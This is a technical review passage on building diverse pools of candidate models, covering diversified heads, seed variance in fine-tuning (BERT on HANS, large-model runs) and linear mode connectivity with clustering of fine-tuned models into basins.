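All three methods aim to overcome simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest rule that fits the data and ignore the others. Changing the seed may not overcome it. Teney and colleagues made collages of four pictures, each of which perfectly predicted the label in training. All 32 networks trained with different seeds used only the handwritten digit, the easiest picture to learn, and did no better than chance on the other three. With the gradient penalty, different networks in a pool of 32 used different pictures, covering all four.

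The table compares the accuracy of the model chosen from each kind of pool. In the DivDis comparison, models were chosen using labeled examples. The other rows give the accuracy of the model that scored highest on the test itself, so they show what perfect selection could achieve.

| Test | Different seeds | Trained to differ | Models in each pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, shortcut always right in training (worst group) | 36.0% | 82.4% (DivDis) | 2 |
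| Collages, hardest of the four parts | 50.1% | 61.1% (gradient penalty) | 32 |
| Photographs of activities in unfamiliar places | 64.9% | 67.1% (gradient penalty) | 64 |
| Objects in an unfamiliar visual style, such as sketches | 82.9% | 84.2% (gradient penalty) | 64 |

The advantage is largest where researchers deliberately made the shortcut predict the label perfectly. The Waterbirds result also benefits from unlabeled data in which half the birds are on the wrong background, the mix that suits DivDis best. The gradient penalty scored 33.4 percent in that test, no better than reseeding, but Lee's team ran it with only two models.

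Gains on more natural data are usually small, but Camelyon17, the tumor dataset with test slides from an unfamiliar hospital, is an exception. Pagliardini and colleagues raised accuracy on it from 80.3 to 93.1 percent using unlabeled slides from the test hospital, and to 88.8 percent using slides from another hospital instead. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of household and office items in several styles, the gain was less than one percentage point.

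Adding more heads may not help much either. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement beyond two, whereas the gradient penalty did better on the collages with 96 models than with 8. They also found that using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, so the starting network may matter more than the number of heads.

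### When the features lack the distinction

However the developer fits the heads, they can only use what the frozen features contain. If φ(x₁) = φ(x₂), then

w·φ(x₁) + b = w·φ(x₂) + b

for every w and b, so every possible head gives the two inputs the same score.

For example, a filter for harmful requests could have two features. Feature a is 1 if the request mentions poison, and feature b is 1 if the person intends harm. The filter blocks the request if the score is positive.

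| Request | a | b | Head A: a − 0.5 | Head B: b − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to poison a neighbor's dog | 1 | 1 | 0.5, block | 0.5, block |
| How to bake bread | 0 | 0 | −0.5, allow | −0.5, allow |
| What to do for a dog that ate rat poison | 1 | 0 | 0.5, block | −0.5, allow |

If the training data contain only requests like the first two, both heads classify them all correctly. The heads disagree on the third request, so labeling it is enough to choose head B. Now suppose the network never learned feature b. The first and third requests then have the same single feature, a = 1, and any head gives both of them the score w + b₀, where w is its weight on a and b₀ is its constant. Every head therefore blocks both requests or allows both, and training the heads to disagree can't produce one that treats the two differently.

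In the coverage formula for candidates that share their pretraining, q is here the chance that the frozen features can support the desired behavior.

Two different inputs rarely have identical features. Their scores differ by w·(φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)), so a head needs large weights to separate nearly identical features, and large weights also amplify noise. A linear head can also fail even when the features contain the needed information. For example, if two features are each 0 or 1, no linear head can flag the inputs in which exactly one of them is 1, but a head with an extra nonlinear layer could.

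Two experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues show where refitting falls short. In one, they joined digits to photographs of cars and trucks, which are much harder to classify than clothing. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new head could not recover the vehicle with high accuracy. The other experiment tested ImageNet classifiers, which tend to judge objects by texture. On pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, a standard network classified by shape 21.4 percent of the time. Fitting a new head to pictures without the usual textures raised this to 34.0 percent, but training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4 percent.

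This is why Pagliardini's team trains whole models, which takes a full training run for each. As a compromise, DivDis trains the shared network along with the heads, so the network can learn features that let the heads differ. Each step takes about twice the compute of an ordinary training step. Its results don't show how well disagreeing heads would work on a frozen network. The closest test is the one with photographs of activities, where the gradient-penalty method used small two-layer heads on frozen features and gained 2.2 points over reseeding.

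### Output layers, reward heads and adapters in language models

A generative language model also ends in a linear layer, which turns the features at each position in the text into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1-405B, this layer takes in about 16,000 features and scores about 128,000 tokens, so it has about 2 billion weights. A developer could freeze the rest of the model and refit this layer on example answers. But they would have to save the features for every token instead of once per example, which takes about 33 terabytes for a billion tokens.

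Retraining only the final layer would probably change the model less than the number of retrained weights suggests. If the final features already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, a new output layer could make the model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal. Because each token the model produces becomes part of its input, that change could affect the whole answer. But the frozen layers still compute the features, so a new output layer can't make the model detect anything those layers don't.

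Final-layer retraining applies more directly to reward models. These are language models with a head that scores responses, and developers use them to train other models or select their outputs. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) adds 100 heads to a reward model with 2 billion parameters, which increases its size by only 0.03 percent. Adding the output of a fixed random network to each head's output helps keep the heads different. The paper's method, HyRe, combines the heads using a few examples of what a particular user prefers, and weights each head in proportion to exp(−loss) on those examples. If the loss counts mistakes, each extra mistake cuts a head's weight to 37 percent of what it was.

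HyRe outperformed existing reward models on a standard benchmark, but it helped much less than fine-tuning when the target was far from the model's original preferences. An ordinary reward model predicted which response people considered more harmless 52.2 percent of the time. Reweighting the heads for harmlessness raised this to 57.7 percent, about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning on harmlessness data, which reached 73.3 percent. According to the paper, reweighting can't recover a target outside the range the heads span.

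Like heads, adapters such as LoRA are small files, and one frozen model can serve many of them. But LoRA adds its matrices inside the network, so it changes φ itself. If two requests have the same final features but differ at an earlier layer, an adapter can learn to carry that difference through to the output. The limit on heads therefore doesn't apply, although an adapter may need many examples to learn a feature that the original network lacks. The developer also can't save the features and reuse them, which is the main saving from training only a head. And because training an adapter has no single best solution, a new seed can lead to a different result.

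## Fine-tuning the same model again with a different seed

A new fine-tuning run can change the model's features, which stay frozen when only the head is retrained. What the run adds to a pool of candidates depends partly on how much of the fine-tuning process the seed controls.

### What the seed changes

In supervised fine-tuning, the seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any weights the developer adds, such as a classifier's new head. LoRA adds matrices in pairs, usually with one starting at random values and the other at zero, so every run begins with the same outputs. If dropout is used, the seed also determines which units switch off at each step. The pretrained weights, the examples and settings such as the learning rate stay the same.

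The seed affects more in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training material. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a model to find items on a computer screen, reports that its seed controls which 8,000 prompts a run uses, their order, and the random choices in the model's attempts. Two runs can therefore train on quite different text.

Two runs with the same seed can also differ slightly. *LODESTAR* (2026), a reinforcement-learning study of question answering, repeated one run with the same training file and seed, and the score changed by 0.001. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the score was 0.0054.

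### One hundred BERT models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI (MNLI). The task is to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Only the new head's starting weights and the order of the training examples varied between runs.

All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary held-out pairs. On average, two models gave the same answer for 93.1 percent of the pairs. They disagreed on the other 6.9 percent, which is less than half their error rate. For Jordan's separately trained image classifiers, the disagreement and error rates were about equal. Some of the shared errors may come from wrong labels in the dataset.

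McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which is designed to detect reliance on three shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but doesn't imply it. The other two are to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken string of words from it, or any complete clause in it. The only possible answers in HANS are that the first sentence implies the second or that it doesn't, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The table shows accuracy on five kinds of pairs for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

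| First sentence → second sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14% | 41% | 70% | 12 |
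| The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | 0% | 12% | 35% | 7 |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |

These differences are too large to be test noise, which would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points even with only 100 pairs of each kind. Every model was also right at least 93 percent of the time when the words overlapped and the first sentence did imply the second, so the better models weren't just rejecting more pairs.

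Choosing the best of the 100 models on the subject-object swap (first row) would raise accuracy on it from the average of 19 percent to 66 percent and barely change the ordinary score. But 66 percent is only modestly better than guessing, and no model got more than 4 percent of the passive sentences right. When none of 100 runs shows a behavior, probably fewer than 3 percent of all runs would, so trying more seeds is a poor way to find it.

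McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima that fit the data equally well, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. They also expected more variation if the pretraining were repeated. Later researchers found that McCoy and colleagues' models fall into clusters.

### When the differences come from failed runs

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) also found large differences between BERT runs, though in ordinary validation scores, especially on small datasets. *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) showed that many such differences come from runs that fail to learn the task. It counted a run as failed if the final model did no better than always giving the most common answer.

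In failed runs, the gradients used to update the weights had nearly vanished in the lower layers, and the training loss stayed close to ln 2, the value for guessing between two answers. The failures attributed to small datasets came from too few training steps. When three datasets were cut to 1,000 examples but the model still trained for the original number of steps, the failures almost disappeared.

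To fix this, they trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 3 and restored bias correction, a part of the Adam training algorithm that the standard BERT recipe omitted. Bias correction keeps the first steps small. The table compares the standard recipe with theirs over 25 seeds, using the larger version of BERT.

| Task | Standard deviation | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one text imply another? | 4.5 → 2.7 | 50.9 → 67.3 | 67.5 → 71.1 |
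| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 3.9 → 0.8 | 84.0 → 90.3 | 91.2 → 91.7 |
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 25.6 → 1.8 | 45.6 → 62.1 | 64.6 → 65.3 |

The new recipe removed 64 percent of the variance on RTE, 96 percent on MRPC and over 99 percent on CoLA. The mean score rose much more than the best score, so most of the variance it removed came from poor runs that nobody would have chosen.

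Mosbach and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to generalization, because runs with almost the same training loss still had different held-out scores. Test noise may account for much of the variation in scores on RTE, which has only 278 held-out examples. Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 points for this noise, which leaves a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for true differences between runs.

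Failed runs can't explain the HANS results. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller version of BERT, which Mosbach and colleagues found to be stable, and a failed run would have had a very low score on ordinary pairs. But failed or poorly optimized runs may explain why Jordan found much larger real differences in the larger BERT than in the smaller one.

### Three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model

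Newer models can also have an occasional bad run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks, so about 4 billion of its weights are active at a time. The team ran one LoRA recipe with three seeds.

| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
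| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Share of reasoning in Greek | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Length of reasoning, in words | 132 | 148 | 152 |

The average score varied by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the team tested. The comparison overturned five conclusions they had already written down. One effect held up when they pooled 15 runs. Models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 6.9 points more than models that had a further stage of training on a mix of reasoning and ordinary examples (p = 0.0008). This effect is still uncertain because the training data also changed between runs, and a test that accounted for this gave p = 0.125.

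Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much the score varies. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. By the study's calculation, a reliable test of a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would need about 11 runs of each. The same formula gives 3 runs of each if the true standard deviation is 2.3 points, and about 400 if it is 27.7.

The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Two scores near 76 and one near 69 could instead mean that the recipe usually works but sometimes fails. With one bad run in three, the failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent.

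The weakest run was still usable, unlike the failed BERT runs. It was weaker partly because of the answer it defaulted to when unsure. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one case, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that a model labeled correctly from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because it labeled them unknown instead. Its accuracy on false and unknown statements did not change.

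More training may fix the missing final lines more easily than trying more seeds would. In a related version of the model, reinforcement learning cut their rate from 24 to 2.5 percent.

The share of reasoning in Greek looked stable across seeds, but it was already at its maximum and had little room to vary. The length of the reasoning varied by 14 percent of its average, slightly more in relative terms than the score did. But that 20-word difference between seeds is small compared with the effect of fine-tuning, which shortened the reasoning from about 1,010 words to about 150. Fine-tuning had little effect on accuracy, so the 7.7-point difference between seeds was enough to hide that effect.

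### Repeated runs of other large models

Other recent studies found smaller differences. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training Llama models, reports average benchmark scores after supervised fine-tuning with different seeds. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model scored between 59.8 and 60.1. Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and the developers kept the best one. Each run of the larger model took 3,200 GPU-hours, or about $6,400 at $2 per GPU-hour. That is a modest price for a possible gain of a point or two, although part of the apparent gain may be luck.

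Recent reinforcement-learning studies also report small differences in overall scores. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model from the same fine-tuned checkpoint completed between 46.8 and 48.8 percent of familiar machine learning tasks. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.32 points for three runs of a 9-billion-parameter model, averaged over 14 benchmarks.

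An average can hide larger variation on individual benchmarks, though. If scores on 14 benchmarks varied independently, averaging them would divide the standard deviation by about 3.7, so a standard deviation of 0.32 in the average could mean about 1.2 points on each benchmark. *PRIOR* (2026) gives separate results for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Across three seeds of one setup, the standard deviation was 1.08 points overall, but 0.75 on one test of reading charts and 3.36 on another.

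Most of these tests measure skills the training was meant to improve, so they don't show whether larger models would vary as widely as BERT did on HANS. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model could still learn the word-overlap shortcut. When they trained it on examples in which the shortcut always worked, its accuracy on the HANS pairs that break the shortcut fell toward zero. They compared training data, not seeds, so this doesn't show how often a new seed would help.

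### Measuring each behavior separately

Changing the seed can affect some behaviors much more than others, even within one fine-tuned model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two models of 7 and 11 billion parameters, using three seeds each. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing an irrelevant high number. Some biases were about the same in every run, while others were almost absent with one seed and much stronger with another. Safety can also vary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

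How much scores vary between seeds may also depend on the training method. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) used several methods to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on school mathematics. Across three seeds, scores varied by 0.5 points with IPO, which learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and by 4.3 points with KTO, which learns from single answers labeled good or bad. Three runs of each are too few to be sure that the methods differ in this way.

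A developer should therefore measure the variation separately for each behavior of interest and subtract the test noise. This takes more than three runs. If the measured standard deviation is 4.4 points and scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval narrows as follows:

| Number of runs | 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 to 27.7 points |
| 5 | 2.6 to 12.6 points |
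| 10 | 3.0 to 8.0 points |
| 20 | 3.3 to 6.4 points |

The developer should also check a promising result with new seeds before crediting the recipe. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model seemed to improve with more data when trained with one seed, as its error score fell from 4.9 to 3.5 percent. With three new seeds, the average was about 4 percent for every amount of data. The original model may still be a good candidate, but another model trained with the same recipe is unlikely to match it.

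Measurements from one pretrained model may not apply to another, because Yang and Park found that only some of the pretrained models they tested were sensitive to the fine-tuning seed.

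## When fine-tuned models settle into separate strategies

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models that differ only in seed, yet some rely on word overlap far more than others. This reliance might vary smoothly from run to run, or the runs might end in a few distinct solutions, each with its own way of doing the task. The second case would change a developer's plans, because ten runs that share a solution may be little more useful than one. To look for such groups, researchers mix the weights of two models and measure how well the resulting model works.

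### Barriers and basins

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two models with the same architecture. Linear interpolation combines them weight by weight:

θ(α) = α × θ_A + (1 − α) × θ_B

An α of 1 gives model A, an α of 0 gives model B, and 0.5 gives their average. The barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss L along this line exceeds the same blend of the two models' own losses:

BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (α × L(θ_A) + (1 − α) × L(θ_B))]

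Two models have linear mode connectivity when this height is about zero, and models that are all connected this way share a basin. The path has to be straight for the test to be very informative, because researchers can usually find a curved path of low loss between any two trained networks.

A small example is a network with two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight and then by an outgoing weight, and the network adds the two results. Its task is to output 1 when the input is 1, and the loss is the squared error.

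| Model | Unit 1 (in, out) | Unit 2 (in, out) | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Halfway from A to B | 1.5, 0.75 | 0, 0 | 1.125 | 0.016 |
| Halfway from A to C | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The barrier between A and B is negligible, while the one between A and C is 0.25. But C is A with its two units swapped, so A and C give the same output for every input. A barrier alone therefore doesn't prove that two models behave differently.

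### The evidence from image models

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for the point in training after which the order of the data no longer affects which basin a network ends in. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, finished training each copy with a different data order, and interpolated between the finished networks' weights. They counted the copies as sharing a basin if error rose by less than 2 points along the way. When they made the copies at the very start, the interpolated networks did no better than guessing, except for the smallest network. Copies of a small CIFAR-10 network shared a basin if they split after 3 percent of training, while copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet had to train together for 20 percent.

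A fully pretrained model is well past that stage, so one might expect every fine-tuning run from it to end in the same basin. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found this for image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick drawings. Two fine-tuned models had no barrier between them, while two models trained from scratch did, even when they started from the same random weights. On clip art, the distance between the weights was 178 for the fine-tuned pair and 822 for the pair trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models also made more similar mistakes. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), attributes the missing barrier to the closeness of the weights, since the loss has less room to rise along a short line.

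Averaging the weights of networks from different basins usually produces a poor network, so a good average suggests that the networks share a basin. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged models instead of choosing one. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, 72 times on ImageNet with different training settings. Their "greedy soup" starts with the most accurate model, goes through the others in order of held-out accuracy, and adds each one only if the averaged model does not get worse.

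| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average over five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best single model | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Average of all 72 | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |

Averaging worked better here than choosing by held-out score, especially out of distribution. However, the two best single models differed by 4 points on the shifted test sets and by only half a point on ImageNet. So models that average well may still differ enough to be worth choosing between, though these varied in training settings as well as seed. Wortsman and colleagues also warn that a high learning rate can take a run out of the shared basin, which is why the greedy soup procedure tests each model it adds.

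These results suggested that a pool made by changing the seed contains only one strategy. This follows if all fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model share a basin and models in one basin solve the task in the same way.

### Two groups of BERT models

Text classifiers behaved differently. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared the five best and five worst of McCoy's 100 models on the HANS pairs that test for reliance on word overlap. They found barriers between good and bad models, but none between two good models or two bad ones. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, where all the models score about the same, so the barriers distinguished the two groups without using any HANS examples.

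Barrier height can miss a ridge between two models, because mixtures of fine-tuned models often have a lower loss than either original. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points on the line are 0.50, 0.20, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.50. The loss never exceeds 0.50, so the barrier height is zero, but a ridge 0.25 high separates two valleys. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap, which is the greatest barrier height on any part of the line:

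CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over β and γ of BH(θ(β), θ(γ))

They calculated this gap for every pair of models, using 512 examples and steps of one tenth along each line. Then they applied spectral clustering, which groups items by the distances between them. It put 88 of the MNLI models in one cluster and 12 in the other. They repeated the analysis with 100 BERT models fine-tuned to recognize questions with the same meaning and 48 fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The table gives average scores out of 100, with standard deviations in brackets.

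| Task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | ordinary | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| MNLI | HANS, word overlap | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |
| Same meaning | ordinary | 87.9 (0.1) | 87.2 (0.2) |
| Same meaning | reordered words | 43.6 (0.5) | 42.4 (0.4) |
| Grammar | ordinary | 60.1 (1.7) | 60.0 (one model) |
| Grammar | sentences from unfamiliar sources | 53.7 (1.5) | 57.6 (one model) |

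On MNLI, the clusters correspond to two strategies. Models in the smaller cluster respond mainly to which words the two sentences share, regardless of order. Models in the larger cluster are sensitive to sentence structure, but on HANS they often wrongly predict that a sentence entails any complete clause it contains. Models in the smaller cluster often avoid that mistake, probably because they don't detect clauses. Which cluster is better therefore depends on the inputs the developer cares about.

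The paraphrase result is weaker. The clusters differ by only 1.2 points on this task's stress test, which rearranges the words of a question so that its meaning may change. Their ordinary scores separate them more cleanly, so a developer could have found the weaker cluster without interpolation. Juneja and colleagues accept that sensitivity to word order may not be the best way to describe how these two basins differ.

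On the grammar task, one model was disconnected from the other 47, and it also scored highest on unfamiliar sentences. If the two facts were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 48. One model is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a rare basin could contain the best candidate. If an average of 1 in 48 runs produced such a model, a developer would need 143 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

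Juneja and colleagues also tested a rival explanation based on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Many researchers believe that models in flatter regions generalize better. For each MNLI model, the team searched for the highest loss within a tiny distance of its weights. This measure predicted HANS scores poorly, much worse than cluster membership did.

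To check whether the weaker models just needed more training, the team compared the paraphrase models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some of the weaker models near the boundary drifted toward the larger cluster. But models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center, so further training would probably not have changed their strategy.

### What a developer gains by counting basins

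A pool of 100 MNLI models contains only two basins. If 12 percent of runs reach the smaller one, a developer needs 24 runs for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one model from it. Two runs are almost always enough to get a model from the larger basin.

Keeping only one model from each basin would be a mistake, though. The averages and standard deviations above imply that the difference between the clusters accounts for only about 29 percent of the variance in HANS scores, and nearly all the rest is variation within the larger cluster. A developer who wants less reliance on word overlap should avoid the smaller basin and then choose among the models in the larger one.

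Because central models stay in their cluster, a developer may be able to identify a run's basin before the run finishes. Suppose the developer wants the basin that 12 percent of runs reach and can recognize it a third of the way through. Of 24 runs, about 21 could stop at that point, reducing the total compute to the equivalent of 10 full runs. Juneja and colleagues suggest this kind of early detection as future work. Runs near the boundary would cause errors, and the developer would first need finished examples from each basin.

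Comparing every pair in a large pool takes a lot of compute. Juneja and colleagues used 114 GPU-hours to do it for 100 models, compared with about 500 to fine-tune the paraphrase models. Comparing each new run with one known model per basin takes less. For models with 8 billion weights, testing nine mixtures of one pair on 512 passages of 500 tokens would cost about 8 cents, at $2 per GPU-hour and 25 percent utilization. At that rate, comparing all pairs among 59 candidates would cost about $140, and comparing each candidate with two reference models would cost about $10.

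A developer who already has a stress test like HANS can run it on every candidate. Interpolation is more useful when nobody has thought of the right stress test yet, because a barrier between two candidates with equal scores is a reason to look for inputs they handle differently.

### When a barrier reflects a real difference

*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on removing barriers that come only from the order of the units. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that independently trained networks would usually be connected if their units were put in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues confirmed this, but only for networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. In *BUMP*'s own experiments on CIFAR-10, large barriers remained after matching in networks of normal or double width. The first demonstration for transformers, the architecture behind BERT and current language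 models, came in 2025 and used a broader set of changes than reordering.

Fine-tuned models start from the same weights, so their units are unlikely to change places. When Juneja and colleagues applied Ainsworth's matching method to their BERT models, the best match it found left every unit where it was. The clusters are therefore probably not an effect of unit order, although the method could have missed a better match. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) provides similar evidence for a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one block of layers, the cosine similarity between the pretrained and post-trained weights was about 1.000. Randomly reordering the units in one version reduced it to 0.002, so post-training had evidently left the units in their original order.

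*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) connects barriers more directly to how a model reaches its answers. It defines two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input harm neither model's performance. For example, a model that recognizes objects by shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on the background, because only the first can tolerate a new background.

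In one experiment, researchers added a small box to each CIFAR-10 picture, with its position revealing the correct label. A network trained on these pictures relied on the box, while one trained on the original pictures ignored it. The loss rose along the straight line between the two networks' weights, even after the researchers matched the networks' units. They found curved paths along which the ordinary loss stayed low, but the networks along those paths did not all respond to the box in the same way.

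Lubana and colleagues conclude that if a barrier remains after accounting for unit order and similar symmetries, the two models must use different mechanisms. This doesn't show that two models without a barrier use the same mechanism. The experiment compared networks trained on different data, so it doesn't show how often a new seed would produce such a difference.

The same work reports that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data often leaves a model connected to its pretrained version and can fail to remove the model's reliance on a misleading cue. The team therefore designed a fine-tuning method that creates a barrier between the two models. On their artificial datasets, it reduced reliance on the cue more than several existing methods did, including Kirichenko's retraining of the final layer. A developer could use a method like this to create a candidate in a new basin instead of relying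 on a random seed to produce one.

### Whether longer pretraining leaves fewer basins

The two clusters did not appear in RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture but longer pretraining and a slightly different training objective. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI also did much better on HANS. Juneja and colleagues found that the barriers between RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models, but did not divide the models into clear groups. The absence of clusters therefore doesn't show that longer pretraining leaves only one basin for fine-tuning to reach.

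Clustering also depends on how fine-tuning begins. Training BERT's new head alone before training the whole network shrank the convexity gaps and eliminated the strong clustering. Training the head alone has a single best solution, so every run starts the second stage from nearly the same place. Fine-tuning a chatbot normally adds no new head, which may be one reason to expect fewer separate basins there.

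*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, predicts the opposite for the largest language models. A training process is path dependent if incidental details, such as the seed, affect where it ends up. The argument has three steps:

1. BERT's pretraining stopped well before convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement, and its fine-tuned versions end in different basins.
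2. RoBERTa and T5, another text model, trained for longer, and their fine-tuned versions are connected.
3. The largest language models see their training text only about once, so they are also far from convergence and should behave like BERT.

If this is right, fine-tuning a large model with several seeds would give a varied pool, which developers could filter by examining the models' internal workings. The post presents this as speculation that experiments could test. The argument's second step is weaker than it looks because large barriers remained between the RoBERTa models. The post also describes Lubana's result as showing that connected models use similar mechanisms, which is the reverse of what the paper claims.

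*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of the link with pretraining. Instead of changing the seed, the researchers copied a network, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both networks with exactly the same data order. This isolates the effect of the starting point. In an image classifier trained from scratch, changing a single weight at the start was enough to cause a barrier between the two trained networks. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5 percent of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large changes caused a barrier.

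Fine-tuning was far more stable than training from scratch. More pretraining made it more stable still for small image classifiers, but not always for language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two tasks that involve judging whether one text supports another, the barriers were largest for the version with the most pretraining. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability in OLMo, an open language model with billions of weights, when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics. These results contradict the simple rule that pretraining closer to convergence produces fewer basins. The researchers speculate that long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original data that small changes disrupt it more easily.

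The experiments also suggest that a developer could add variety with little extra compute by slightly disturbing the pretrained weights before each run, since larger changes to the weights, made earlier in fine-tuning, produced higher barriers. But a higher barrier doesn't guarantee a useful difference. In some of the image experiments, averaging the two copies' predictions worked better the more their internal representations differed, but in others it didn't.

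### Tests on large language models

Whether the weights of large language models can be usefully averaged seems to depend heavily on when their training runs separate. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) averaged the weights of independently pretrained language models and found that the resulting model performed close to randomly, as expected if each model was in its own basin. When the runs instead continued training from an existing model, the averaged model slightly outperformed an ensemble of the same models.

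Other work finds the same for mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected high-quality text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) ran this stage three times from one 7-billion-parameter model, with a different data order each time. For each of six mixtures of training text, averaging the three models gave one at least as good as the best of them. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) compared two branches of a 2-billion-parameter model that differed only in the random seed used to shuffle the data. The branches averaged 49.5 and 49.6, and a combination of the two reached 50.1. The choice between the branches still mattered, because one was better at mathematics and code and the other at general knowledge.

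*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tests ways of merging models that make decisions in a single pass. Two of its models, fine-tuned with different seeds, disagreed on 9.5 percent of test decisions, so they were not interchangeable. Averaging their weights caused no measurable loss of accuracy, which suggests that they share a basin. The average was a third distinct model, disagreeing with each original on 5.2 percent of decisions.

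Two models can behave very differently and still share a basin if the loss doesn't measure that behavior. Wang measured the loss on Wikipedia text while interpolating between pretrained models and their post-trained versions, and found no barrier for four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 families. Post-training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so the lack of a barrier on ordinary text is little evidence that two candidates are equally safe.

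Wang also found exceptions. The loss rose by about 2.7 along the line for Llama-3.2-1B, and by 6.7 to 7.8 for versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had gone through much more training on code or mathematics. A rise of 0.7 means the model gives the correct next token about half its earlier probability. Extensive further training can evidently move a model into a new basin, but it uses more compute than a short fine-tuning run.

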